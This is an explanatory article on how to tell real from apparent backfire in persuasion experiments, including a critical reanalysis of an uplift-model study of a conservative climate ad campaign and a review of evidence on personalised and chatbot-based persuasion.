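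Averaging the answers to several questions about the same opinion cancels out some of the noise. In the studies that Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of those that combined several questions. Studies with better questions may also have been better in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to more reliable measurement.

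In a randomised experiment, unreliable answers don't bias the average effect, because both groups answer equally erratically. But they make large chance differences more common, and a researcher who measures the same thing in several ways may find a backfire on only one measure. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment in which people read a correction from a source they had reason to distrust. Their open-ended answers relied more on the misinformation, but their rating-scale answers did not.

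### Scales with no room at the top

A person who already rates the tram line 10 out of 10 can't give it a higher rating, however much they like the leaflet. This is a ceiling effect. If a leaflet makes half of the keenest supporters keener by 1 point and the other half cooler by 1 point, the true average effect on them is zero. The survey records only the losses, and shows an average fall of half a point. A control group doesn't solve this, because the scale hides gains only where there are gains to hide. (Researchers can instead build scales with room above the usual maximum.)

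More often, a ceiling effect just makes a message look useless. Hackenburg and Margetts also tested messages about renewable energy, and none had a detectable effect. They note that support was already extremely high, which may be why. A model built to find people who respond badly could easily pick out committed supporters in such data, since their scores can only stay the same or fall.

### Searching many subgroups

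Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. On average, half of these false positives will be backfires, so a message with no effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant backfire in any one group. With 20 separate groups, the chance of at least one such backfire is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Combining just two sexes, four age bands, three party affiliations and four levels of education gives 96 groups, in which a message with no effect would produce an average of 2.4 significant backfires.

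A claim about Marmite and meat provides a real example. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' second experiment, people who had read a correction believed the claim more three weeks later than the control group had when it first saw it. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large by chance, was 0.022. That would have passed the usual test if this had been the only claim, but there were 21. A standard adjustment for multiple tests requires the most extreme of 21 results to have a p-value below about 0.0024, and the Marmite backfire was not significant after the adjustment.

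The older research on backfire is harder to judge because researchers often reported one subgroup without making clear how many they had examined. According to Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, studies of corrections that challenge people's worldview found backfire almost exclusively in subgroups, which differed from study to study. One study found it among Republicans, another only among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and another among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008. The subgroups may differ because different issues provoke different people, but chance findings would also appear in different subgroups from one study to the next.

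### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they can stop being alike if people drop out. Suppose 1,000 people get a tram leaflet and 1,000 get nothing, and half of each group would support the tram if left alone. The leaflet turns 50 supporters into opponents, a backfire of 5 percentage points. It also irritates 100 of the opponents so much that they abandon the survey. Of the 900 people who remain, 450 support the tram, which is 50%, the same as in the control group, so the backfire doesn't show up in the results.

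Dropout can also create an apparent backfire. If the leaflet changes nobody's mind but sends 100 keen supporters to the tram campaign's website, and they never return to finish the survey, measured support will fall from 500 out of 1,000 (50%) to 400 out of 900 (44%).

Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and whether those who left had different opinions at the start. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias, since one group may have lost supporters and the other opponents. Researchers can also calculate the range of results that the missing people could have produced. In the first example, support in the leaflet group would be 45% if all the missing people opposed the tram and 55% if they all supported it, so the leaflet's effect lies between −5 and +5 points, before allowing for chance.

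### How many participants does it take?

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

In this formula, p is the share who say yes and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a 5-point effect when about half of people say yes, n is 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or just under 1,600 people per group, so an experiment with a message group and a control group needs about 3,200.

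Detecting the same effect in a subgroup takes just as many people from that subgroup. If the people who may be reacting badly make up a tenth of the sample, the experiment has to include about 32,000 people to get 3,200 of them. Smaller effects require much larger samples, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to d squared. A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a tailored message falling 1 point short of a generic one.

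An experiment that is too small will usually miss a real backfire, but it can also exaggerate one. If 3,200 people are split evenly between those who get the message and those who don't, a subgroup of one tenth has 160 people on each side. The margin of error on the effect in that subgroup is about 11 points. If the message actually lowers support there by 5 points, the experiment has about a one in seven chance of finding a statistically significant backfire. When it does find one, the estimate has to be at least 11 points, more than twice the true effect. A dramatic backfire in a small subgroup should therefore make readers more suspicious, especially if the average effect on everyone was only a few points.

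### What careful analysts do

The simplest protection is to choose the subgroups before looking at the results, and preferably to pre-register them, which means publishing the list before collecting any data. Readers then know how many comparisons the researchers planned. This works well when researchers have a theory about who will react badly. It doesn't suit uplift models, which are meant to find groups that nobody thought of, so those models need other checks.

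*How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) reviews 133 applied papers that used causal forests. Only 54 of them analysed experiments, and most of the others relied on adjusting for recorded differences between people. In 33 papers, the researchers drew a histogram of the estimated effects on individuals. Rehill points out that these histograms can't separate real variation in how people respond from noise around a single constant effect. For instance, if a message raises everyone's chance of saying yes by 2 percentage points and the typical error in each estimate is 4 points, about 31% of the estimates will be negative even though the message has harmed nobody.

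Another 35 papers reported how much the forest relied on each characteristic. These scores usually come without margins of error, and Rehill worries that researchers use them to choose subgroups and then test those subgroups on the same data, which can make chance patterns look like real differences. Many of the samples were also small. Rehill suggests starting with one overall test of whether the effect varies, and examining how different people respond only if it does.

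One such test builds on the usual check of an uplift model. The analyst ranks held-out participants by predicted effect, measures the actual average effect in the top tenth, the top two tenths and so on, and subtracts the average effect on all participants from each. A weighted average of these differences, called the rank-weighted average treatment effect, should be close to zero if the ranking is worthless. Only 9 of the 133 papers used this test or something similar.

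The test works only if none of the held-out people were in the training data. When analysts resample the data before splitting it, as Harinen and colleagues did, copies of the same person can end up in both the training and test sets.

Passing a ranking test shows that some people respond more than others, not that anyone responds badly. In the student aid reminder experiment, Athey and colleagues estimated that the effect was 3 to 5 points larger among students with above-median predictions than among the rest. The model had found a real difference, but there was no sign that the reminders put anyone off. To claim a backfire, an analyst has to show that the actual effect in the bottom group is negative, with a margin of error that excludes zero. Predictions alone are not enough, because even with tens of thousands of students, Athey and colleagues found the individual estimates noisy and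 unlikely to be well calibrated. Students with a predicted effect of 10 points, for example, might not show an average effect of 10 points.

The best check is to run the experiment again. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to repeat a study in which vaccine corrections had seemed to backfire. This time the researchers asked questions before the corrections as well as after, and used several questions for each outcome. They also added a version that listed the myths, labelled as myths, without the facts, which in theory should have been especially likely to backfire. They could not reproduce the backfire. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer report that Wood and Porter also found no backfire when they corrected claims on 52 politically charged issues, in experiments with more than 10,000 people.

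A repeat study can also be much smaller than the original. Once a model has identified the tenth of the audience that seems to react badly, researchers can recruit only people who fit that description and send the message to a random half of them. They would then need about 3,200 people instead of 32,000.

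## Did a climate advertising campaign backfire on some of its audience?

New Climate Voices was an American advertising campaign in which conservatives tried to persuade other conservatives that global warming is real. In a 2019 field experiment, researchers found that it raised belief in global warming among Republicans. Harinen and colleagues then trained an uplift model on the results and concluded that the advertisements had also weakened some people's belief in climate change. They advised campaigns to aim such advertisements at younger non-white people and avoid middle-aged white people.

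### The field experiment

Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson and colleagues published the experiment in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). They wanted to reach Republicans because the two parties were far apart on the issue. According to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, 83% of Democrats but 22% of Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the President and Congress.

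The fullest account of the experiment comes from The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters. The videos featured four speakers: Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. Each argued from their own background. Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas, and Grist reports that Inglis argued that acting on climate change doesn't have to mean bigger government. The idea was that people are more willing to accept an unwelcome message from someone who shares their identity.

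The advertisements ran on Facebook, YouTube and other websites from 19 July to 20 August 2019, in two closely contested congressional districts, one near St. Louis, Missouri, and the other near Atlanta, Georgia. The researchers randomly assigned each ZIP code (an American postal area) either to get the advertisements or to serve as a control. People in the ZIP codes that got them saw about seven on average.

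The campaign targeted people in the chosen ZIP codes who were predicted to be "cautious" or "doubtful" about climate change. *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021), written on behalf of the advertising firm that did the targeting, describes how the firm found these people by combining voter files with models from two data companies. Goldberg told Grist that trying to sway people who are solidly on the left or right is either not much use or too difficult. The campaign therefore chose its audience by predicted opinion, before anyone had modelled who would respond. Election campaigns used to do much the same when they assumed that voters in the middle were the most persuadable.

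A polling firm surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards. The first survey helped show whether opinion was changing regardless of the campaign. The second covered 800 people from ZIP codes that got the advertisements and 800 from ZIP codes that did not.

| Share who say that global warming... | No advertisements | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| is happening (Republicans) | 33% | 40% |
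| is caused by humans (Republicans) | 19% | 29% |
| will harm future generations (Republicans) | 25% | 41% |
| is happening (Democrats) | 87% | 93% |
| is caused by humans (Democrats) | 76% | 85% |

*U.S. climate ads by conservatives, for conservatives, shift views* (Sherfinski, 2021) reports that Republicans also thought the issue more important, by 11 points. "I think the big takeaway is ... that it works," Goldberg said. The experiment did not measure how long the effects lasted or whether the same videos would work in solidly Republican districts.

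The second survey included 540 Republicans. If half of them lived in ZIP codes with the advertisements, the margins of error are roughly 8 points on the 7-point gain, 7 points on the 10-point gain and 8 points on the 16-point gain. A simple comparison therefore can't rule out an effect of zero for the 7-point gain, though a more elaborate analysis could narrow the margins a little. The evidence that the campaign persuaded Republicans is reasonably good, but it is weakest on the basic question of whether global warming is happening.

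### The reanalysis

Harinen and colleagues had 11 characteristics for each respondent, including age and ethnicity. They used a T-learner, with one model for people who got the advertisements and another for the controls. Both models used gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. The procedure had four steps:

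1. Build a new dataset by drawing people at random from the survey with replacement, like drawing names from a hat and putting each one back.
2. Put 80% of the draws into the training data and the other 20% into the test data.
3. Train the T-learner on the training data and use it to predict the effect of the advertisements on each person in the test data.
4. Rank the people in the test data by predicted effect, divide them into tenths, and compare the actual beliefs of the people who got the advertisements with those of the controls in each tenth.

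They did this 1,000 times. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted effect, belief in climate change was 45 points lower among those who got the advertisements than among controls. In the highest tenth, it was 64 points higher.

These effects are enormous. For belief to fall by 45 points, at least 45 of every 100 people in the group must have stopped believing in climate change because of the roughly seven online advertisements they each saw. That loss would be more than six times the average gain among Republicans.

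There seems to be no published reply to the paper. The two checks below are new calculations based only on the paper's tables and its description of its method.

### The same people in the training and test data

The order of the first two steps is a problem because some people appear in the new dataset two or three times, and copies of the same person could end up in both the training data and the test data.

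It is easy to work out how often this happened. With 1,600 people, the training data contains 1,280 draws. A person in the test data is new to the model only if all 1,280 of those draws missed them, and each draw misses them with probability 1,599/1,600:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1600}\right)^{1280} \approx e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$$

So each case in the test data had about a 55% chance of being somebody the model had already trained on.

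This would make almost any model look better than it is, but it is particularly misleading for a T-learner. Suppose the advertisements had no effect on anybody, and two thirds of people believe in climate change with or without them. Suppose also that the training data include a woman who got the advertisements and does not believe. The model for people who got the advertisements was trained on her answer, so it predicts a low chance of belief for people like her. The control model was not trained on her answer and predicts about two thirds. Subtracting the control prediction from the other makes it look as if the advertisements put her off, so she ends up near the bottom of the ranking.

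A man in the control group who believes may also end up in the bottom tenth. The control model was trained on his answer, so it gives him a high chance of believing, while the other model gives him about two thirds. The bottom tenth therefore fills up with non-believers who got the advertisements and believers who did not. When the analyst compares these two groups, the advertisements seem to have backfired badly. The top tenth has the opposite mix, so it shows a large gain.

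An extreme case shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose the models have perfectly memorised every answer in their training data, which includes 55% of the people in the bottom tenth. Among those people, none who got the advertisements believe in climate change and all of the controls do. Among the other 45%, belief is equally common in the advertisement and control groups. The advertisements would then appear to lower belief by 55 percentage points in the bottom tenth and, by the same reasoning, raise it by 55 points in the top tenth. These results are similar to the reported −45 and +64, even though the advertisements had no effect in this example.

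Real models don't memorise their training data perfectly, which would make the illusion smaller. But people whose answers the model was trained on would tend to get the most extreme predictions, and so be overrepresented in the top and bottom tenths, which would make it larger. Only rerunning the analysis without the overlap could show how much of the reported pattern came from it.

Each tenth of the test data held only about 32 people, so the margin of error in a single run was about 33 points. Repeating the procedure 1,000 times averages out much of the luck in dividing up the data, but it doesn't remove the effect of the overlap, which pushes the results in the same direction every time. The 1,000 resampled datasets also contain no more people than the original survey.

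Machine-learning researchers call this kind of error leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 329 papers. The types they list include duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets, and training and test cases that come from the same people. They also reanalysed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better.

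Research on premature birth offers a close parallel. Researchers who have few examples of a rare outcome sometimes create artificial ones that closely resemble the real ones. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) show that doing this before setting aside the test data can make a model look much more accurate than it is. They generated 10,000 cases from random numbers and labelled a tenth of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. They then measured how often a model scored a positive case above a negative one, which should be half the time by chance. The result was 0.95 when they created the artificial cases before splitting the data, and 0.48 when they split the data first.

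Vandewiele and colleagues also reproduced 11 published studies that claimed high accuracy in predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. They could get close to the published results only by making the same mistake. One study's reported score of 0.99 fell to 0.62 when they split the data first.

Harinen and colleagues could have avoided the problem by splitting the data before resampling it, or by testing each model on the people left out of its draw. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the original sample, or nearly 600 of the 1,600 people, so the second option would also have given them a larger test group.

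### The regression tables

The paper's two regression tables are better evidence of whether anybody reacted badly. The regressions estimate the average effect in each group directly from the survey, without ranking people by predictions, so the overlap between training and test data doesn't affect them.

Using regressions, Harinen and colleagues estimated the effect on white respondents at −0.8 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 2.7. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect could easily be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4 or 5. The advertisements may have done nothing for white respondents on average, but there is no sign that they did much harm.

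The estimates for middle-aged people look worse, at about −6 points for ages 45 to 54 and −8 for ages 55 to 64. Their standard errors take an extra step to derive. A regression of this kind estimates the effect in one reference group, and then how much the effect in each other group differs from it. The estimated difference contains the chance errors of both groups, and for separate groups of people the squares of the standard errors add up. To get the standard error for one age group, we therefore subtract:

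$$SE_{\text{group}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{difference}}^2 - SE_{\text{reference}}^2}$$

This gives standard errors of about 5.7 points for ages 45 to 54 and 5.2 for ages 55 to 64. Both are plausible for a survey of this size. If two thirds of people believe in climate change, comparing 150 people who were shown advertisements with 150 who were not would give a standard error of 5.4 points.

| Group | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | 95% range |
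|---|---|---|---|
| White respondents | −0.8 | 2.7 | −6 to +4 |
| Ages 45 to 54 | about −6 | about 5.7 | −17 to +5 |
| Ages 55 to 64 | about −8 | about 5.2 | −18 to +2 |

All three ranges include zero. If the advertisements had no effect on people aged 55 to 64, a gap of at least 8 points in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. For ages 45 to 54, a gap of at least 6 points would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

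The case for backfire looks strongest if we combine the two age groups, but this overstates the evidence because we would be combining them after seeing that both estimates are negative. Even then, the loss is about 7 points with a margin of error of 7.5, so the interval only just includes zero. The usual 5% threshold is also too lenient here, because Harinen and colleagues had 11 characteristics to search, and age and ethnicity stood out in the same survey that supplied the regression estimates.

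The assignment by ZIP code adds further uncertainty. Neighbours tend to resemble each other in income, education and politics, so 20 people from one ZIP code tell us less than 20 people whom the researchers assigned one by one. The standard correction multiplies the squared standard error by:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of respondents per ZIP code, and ρ measures how alike people in the same ZIP code are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 1,600 people came from 80 ZIP codes, with 20 people in each, and ρ was 0.05. The standard error for the whole sample would then be about 40% larger than the simple formula gives. For an age group with only four people per ZIP code, it would be about 7% larger, which would raise the standard error for ages 55 to 64 from 5.2 to about 5.6 points. This correction alone would not change the conclusion about the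 middle-aged groups, but it would slightly reduce the already limited evidence of backfire.

The tables suggest that the advertisements worked better on some people, especially younger and non-white respondents, than on others. They don't establish that the effect reversed for anybody. A large effect in one group and no effect in another, with some noise added, would produce similar tables.

### What a campaign should do with this result

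Harinen and colleagues are right that an average gain can hide losses. Goldberg and colleagues designed the videos for conservatives and aimed them at a particular part of that audience, so it was reasonable to ask how everyone else reacted.

Their advice to run a pilot before paying for a full campaign is also sound. A pilot with random assignment costs little compared with a national campaign, and it can show that a message fails to persuade its intended audience. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point loss among people aged 55 to 64, a pilot would need about 1,100 people of that age, assuming again that two thirds of them believe in climate change and that the researchers assign people individually. The 2019 survey probably had only about 300 people in that age group.

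Avoiding white middle-aged people is harder to justify on this evidence, even leaving aside whether it is fair to choose an audience by race or age. A campaign might skip them to save money, which requires only that the advertisements persuade more people elsewhere. The near-zero estimate for white respondents gives some support to that reason, although the range still allows a gain of 4 points. A campaign might also skip them to prevent harm, which requires evidence that the advertisements reduce belief.

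The New Climate Voices campaign set out to persuade Republicans, most of whom are white and many of whom are middle-aged. A campaign that avoided white middle-aged people might gain more believers per dollar but miss much of its intended audience.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the New Climate Voices experiment to see whether the same groups react badly. Harinen and colleagues presented their paper, with its conclusion unchanged, at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

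*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from other climate messages. It tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several pre-registered attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, contrary to theories that predict targeted messages will work much better on one side.

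*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that the message emphasising the scientific consensus did most to convince people that the world has warmed, but even that message moved beliefs by only a few points. This small effect doesn't contradict the larger gains that Goldberg and colleagues found, because it came from short messages in a survey rather than a month of videos. It does make a 45-point loss from a few advertisements harder to believe. But Voelkel and colleagues compared people by party, so their results can't settle whether a message backfires on people of a particular age or ethnicity.

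Better evidence that climate messages can backfire on an identifiable group may come from outside the United States. *Analyzing heterogeneity in the effects of behavioral climate interventions on individual beliefs* is a preprint about 11 interventions meant to strengthen belief in climate change, such as presenting it as a risk close to home. Its main trial had 59,508 participants in 63 countries. The preprint reports that interventions that work in richer countries (the "Global North") often backfire in poorer ones (the "Global South"), and that even the intervention with the best average effect failed to strengthen belief in 20% of individuals, though the 20% figure has to rest on a model's predictions.

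The regional finding is easier to check because, in a trial of that size, researchers can compare thousands of people in poorer countries who received an intervention with people in the same countries who did not. The claim of a 45-point backfire in the climate campaign rested on groups of about 32 people.

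## How much does personalisation add to persuasion?

New Climate Voices used data to choose its viewers but did not tailor its videos to each one. Tailoring might have persuaded more people, and many experiments have tried to measure how much it adds. In the largest, giving a chatbot personal information about the people it talked to added about 0.4 points to an average effect of about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some smaller studies found much bigger gains, and others found none.

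The results differ partly because "personalised" can mean several things. A sender can pick a ready-made message for each person, write a message to fit a profile, give the profile to a chatbot before a conversation, or answer the reasons a person has given for their opinion. Fitting messages to profiles brings small and unreliable gains. Answering people's own reasons looks more promising, though few experiments have compared this with a good generic message.

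### Picking a ready-made message

A campaign with ten finished advertisements can show everybody the one that did best in tests, or use a model to pick one for each person. Picking helps only if different advertisements work on different people. Suppose all ten are equally good on average, but the effect of each varies between people, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of s points. Suppose also that the model's predictions of this variation have a correlation of r with the truth. If the variation follows a bell curve, the average gain from picking is about:

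$$\text{gain} = 1.54 \times r \times s$$

The factor is 1.54 because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 SDs above the mean. If s is 2 points and r is 0.3, the gain is 0.9 points. With only two advertisements to choose from, the factor falls to 0.56 and the gain to 0.3 points.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) built such a system for American policy debates. They first showed people randomly chosen messages and measured how much each message persuaded different kinds of people. A model trained on these results then picked messages for new participants. They compared its picks with the message that had done best overall and with messages chosen at random. In their first experiment, which covered an immigration bill and universal basic income, the model's picks were on average at least 70% more persuasive than these alternatives.

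The 70% figure is relative, like the 13% rise in vaccinations in the flu example. If the best single message moves opinion by 3 points, a message that is 70% more persuasive moves it by about 5. The advantage came mostly from one of the two policies, and MIT Sloan notes that it was smaller in a second experiment, in which the model chose which policy to talk about. Using more than one characteristic at a time added no benefit, so a campaign could probably have got the same result from a simple rule, such as one message for Democrats and another for Republicans.

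Personalisation can add even less to advertisements for well-known candidates. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. According to the paper's title, the effects were small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". This means s in the formula above is small, so even a perfect model would add little persuasion by swapping one advertisement for another. Most people already had firm views on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Fewer had firm views on the immigration bill, which may be why picking messages worked better there.

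Success in selling products is weak evidence about politics for another reason. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that a platform can see who bought a product and use that information to keep improving its targeting. Campaigns have no comparably reliable record of whose mind they changed.

### Writing a message to fit a profile

Language models can write a message for each person instead of choosing from ten prewritten ones. Matz and colleagues, who had run the Facebook experiments on extraverts and introverts, published one of the first tests of this approach in 2024. Only the last of their new studies compared tailored advertisements with generic ones.

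In that study, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers for each of 297 people, tailored to the person's most unusual personality trait. People who saw the tailored Rome advertisement before the generic one said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic one first. The gap was $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions. For the trainers, neither comparison showed a statistically significant gain.

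Even the result for Rome is hard to attribute to personality. The generic advertisement came from a one-line request that gave ChatGPT no angle, while the tailored request supplied one. Any clear angle might have beaten the generic version. Mismatched advertisements would have tested this, but the study had none.

Simchon and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit different personalities. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, report that the tailored advertisements had a slight advantage over generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage when they measured opinions among 8,587 people. Across all issues, GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and its generic messages by 6.2, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

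All of these studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well current models can tailor a message. More recent results are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals, and personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. The paper suggests that the message creators and recipients were better matched in that study.

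A profile can also be accurate and relevant but unhelpful. Suppose the city council from the tram example knows why people oppose the line and which of them drive to work.

| Main worry about the tram | All opponents | Opponents who drive to work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40% | 36% |
| Building work | 30% | 24% |
| Parking | 20% | 32% |
| Something else | 10% | 8% |

Suppose a leaflet wins over 10% of the people whose main worry it addresses and 2% of the rest. A generic leaflet about cost then wins over 5.2% of opponents. Drivers are more likely than other people to worry about parking, but cost is still their most common worry, so the cost leaflet is still the best one for them and knowing who drives adds nothing. If a council sent drivers the parking leaflet because it seemed made for them, it would win over 4.6% of them instead of 4.9%. If it asked all the opponents what bothered them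 and addressed that, it would win over 10%.

### Giving a chatbot the profile

Salvi and colleagues tested whether personal information makes a debater more persuasive. They recruited 820 Americans, gave each a topic and a side, and had them debate another person or GPT-4 in writing for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

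GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human debater without it. That figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gain from personalisation is the ratio of the two results, 1.817/1.213, or about 1.5. If 40 in every 100 people would have agreed more after debating the uninformed GPT-4, about 50 would have done so after debating the informed version. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the ratio between about 1.04 and 2.2, so the true gain could be almost nothing or very large. Human debaters did not seem to benefit from the same information.

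Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran a larger comparison. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about school education. GPT-4 always made a counter-attitudinal argument, which means it argued against the view the participant already held. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four approaches:

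- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

They had predicted that the approaches would get more persuasive in that order. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The typical effect was 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points between approaches, so a gain of half a point from tailoring could have gone unnoticed.

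Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The main arguments of the generic and tailored messages largely overlapped. This helped the researchers isolate the effect of presentation, but it also means that GPT-4 mostly tailored the wording rather than the argument. In the tram example, that would be like sending everybody the leaflet about cost, with one version written for pensioners and another for students.

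The largest test could detect much smaller gains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The study later appeared in *Science*. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

1. They told the model how strongly the person agreed with the statement at the start, and gave it the person's written explanation of why.
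2. They trained the model on earlier conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political details, such as age and party.
3. They used a separate model, which also had all of this information, to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is almost certainly real, but it is much smaller than the effects of other changes to the chatbot.

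| Change to the chatbot | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend fitted across models. The figure for choosing replies depends on the kind of model, since the same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them shows how much a company's later training can matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

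The 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing things about a person in advance, such as why they disagree, compared with finding them out during the conversation. They don't include everything a chatbot can gain by responding to the person, because people can also tell a chatbot without a profile why they disagree.

Conversations may persuade more than fixed messages partly because the model can respond to what people say. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which also gave people more to read and more time to think, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the model's responses to what they said.

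### Answering the reasons people give

Two people of the same age, income and political party may dislike heat pumps for different reasons, one because of the noise and the other because of the price. A persuader could learn this by asking each of them a single question, but not from their demographic profiles.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used this approach on conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief changed little among people who chatted about something unrelated. This was surprising because many researchers had thought such beliefs were nearly impossible to change through argument. However, no group received a generic rebuttal of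 the same length and quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from addressing each person's own evidence.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) comes closer to isolating that. A language model asked people about an issue they cared about and identified a "focal belief", meaning one that they described as central to their view. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read one of three texts:

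- a factual argument against the focal belief
- a factual argument against another belief that was relevant to the issue but that the person hadn't mentioned
- an unrelated text

Both arguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects were still present a week later. The argument against the focal belief changed people's overall attitudes more, and the change lasted longer. This may explain why fact-checks so often correct a belief without changing the attitude that seems to depend on it. For example, a homeowner whose objection to heat pumps isn't about cost may accept that they are cheaper to run than expected and still not want one.

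Even this comparison probably exaggerates the gain over a good generic message, which can answer the most common objection without the sender asking people anything. In the tram example, a leaflet that answers somebody's main worry wins over 8 more people in every 100 than one that answers a different worry. It wins over only 4.8 more than the generic leaflet about cost, because cost is the main worry of 40% of opponents.

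Once a chatbot is addressing a person's specific claim, also fitting the argument to their values may add little. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election. Participants described the fraud they believed in, and a chatbot fact-checked it. One version tailored its information to the claim, while another also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and there was no significant difference between the two versions. The people who had believed most strongly changed their minds the most, but regression to the mean would explain some of this unless the analysis compared them with equally convinced people in the control group.

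Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also gave their chatbots people's own reasons, yet found a gain of less than 1 point. The results are compatible if persuasion depends on the chatbot answering those reasons at some point. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, the comparison group read about a belief they had not mentioned and had no chance to object. In the larger Hackenburg study, people could raise their objections during the conversation, whether or not the chatbot knew them in advance. The two studies also covered different issues, and nobody seems to have tested both designs on the same one.

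### Liking a message and being persuaded by it

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement and what they would pay. An outgoing person may enjoy an advertisement for Rome full of parties and new friends, and rate it highly, without wanting to visit any more than before.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate how much a message persuades. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they perceived, but did not consistently change what they donated. The same problem could affect work on replies to abusive posts. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than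 Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a benefit from fitting replies to their context, but it looks at how adequate and persuasive the replies seem, not whether anybody changes their mind.

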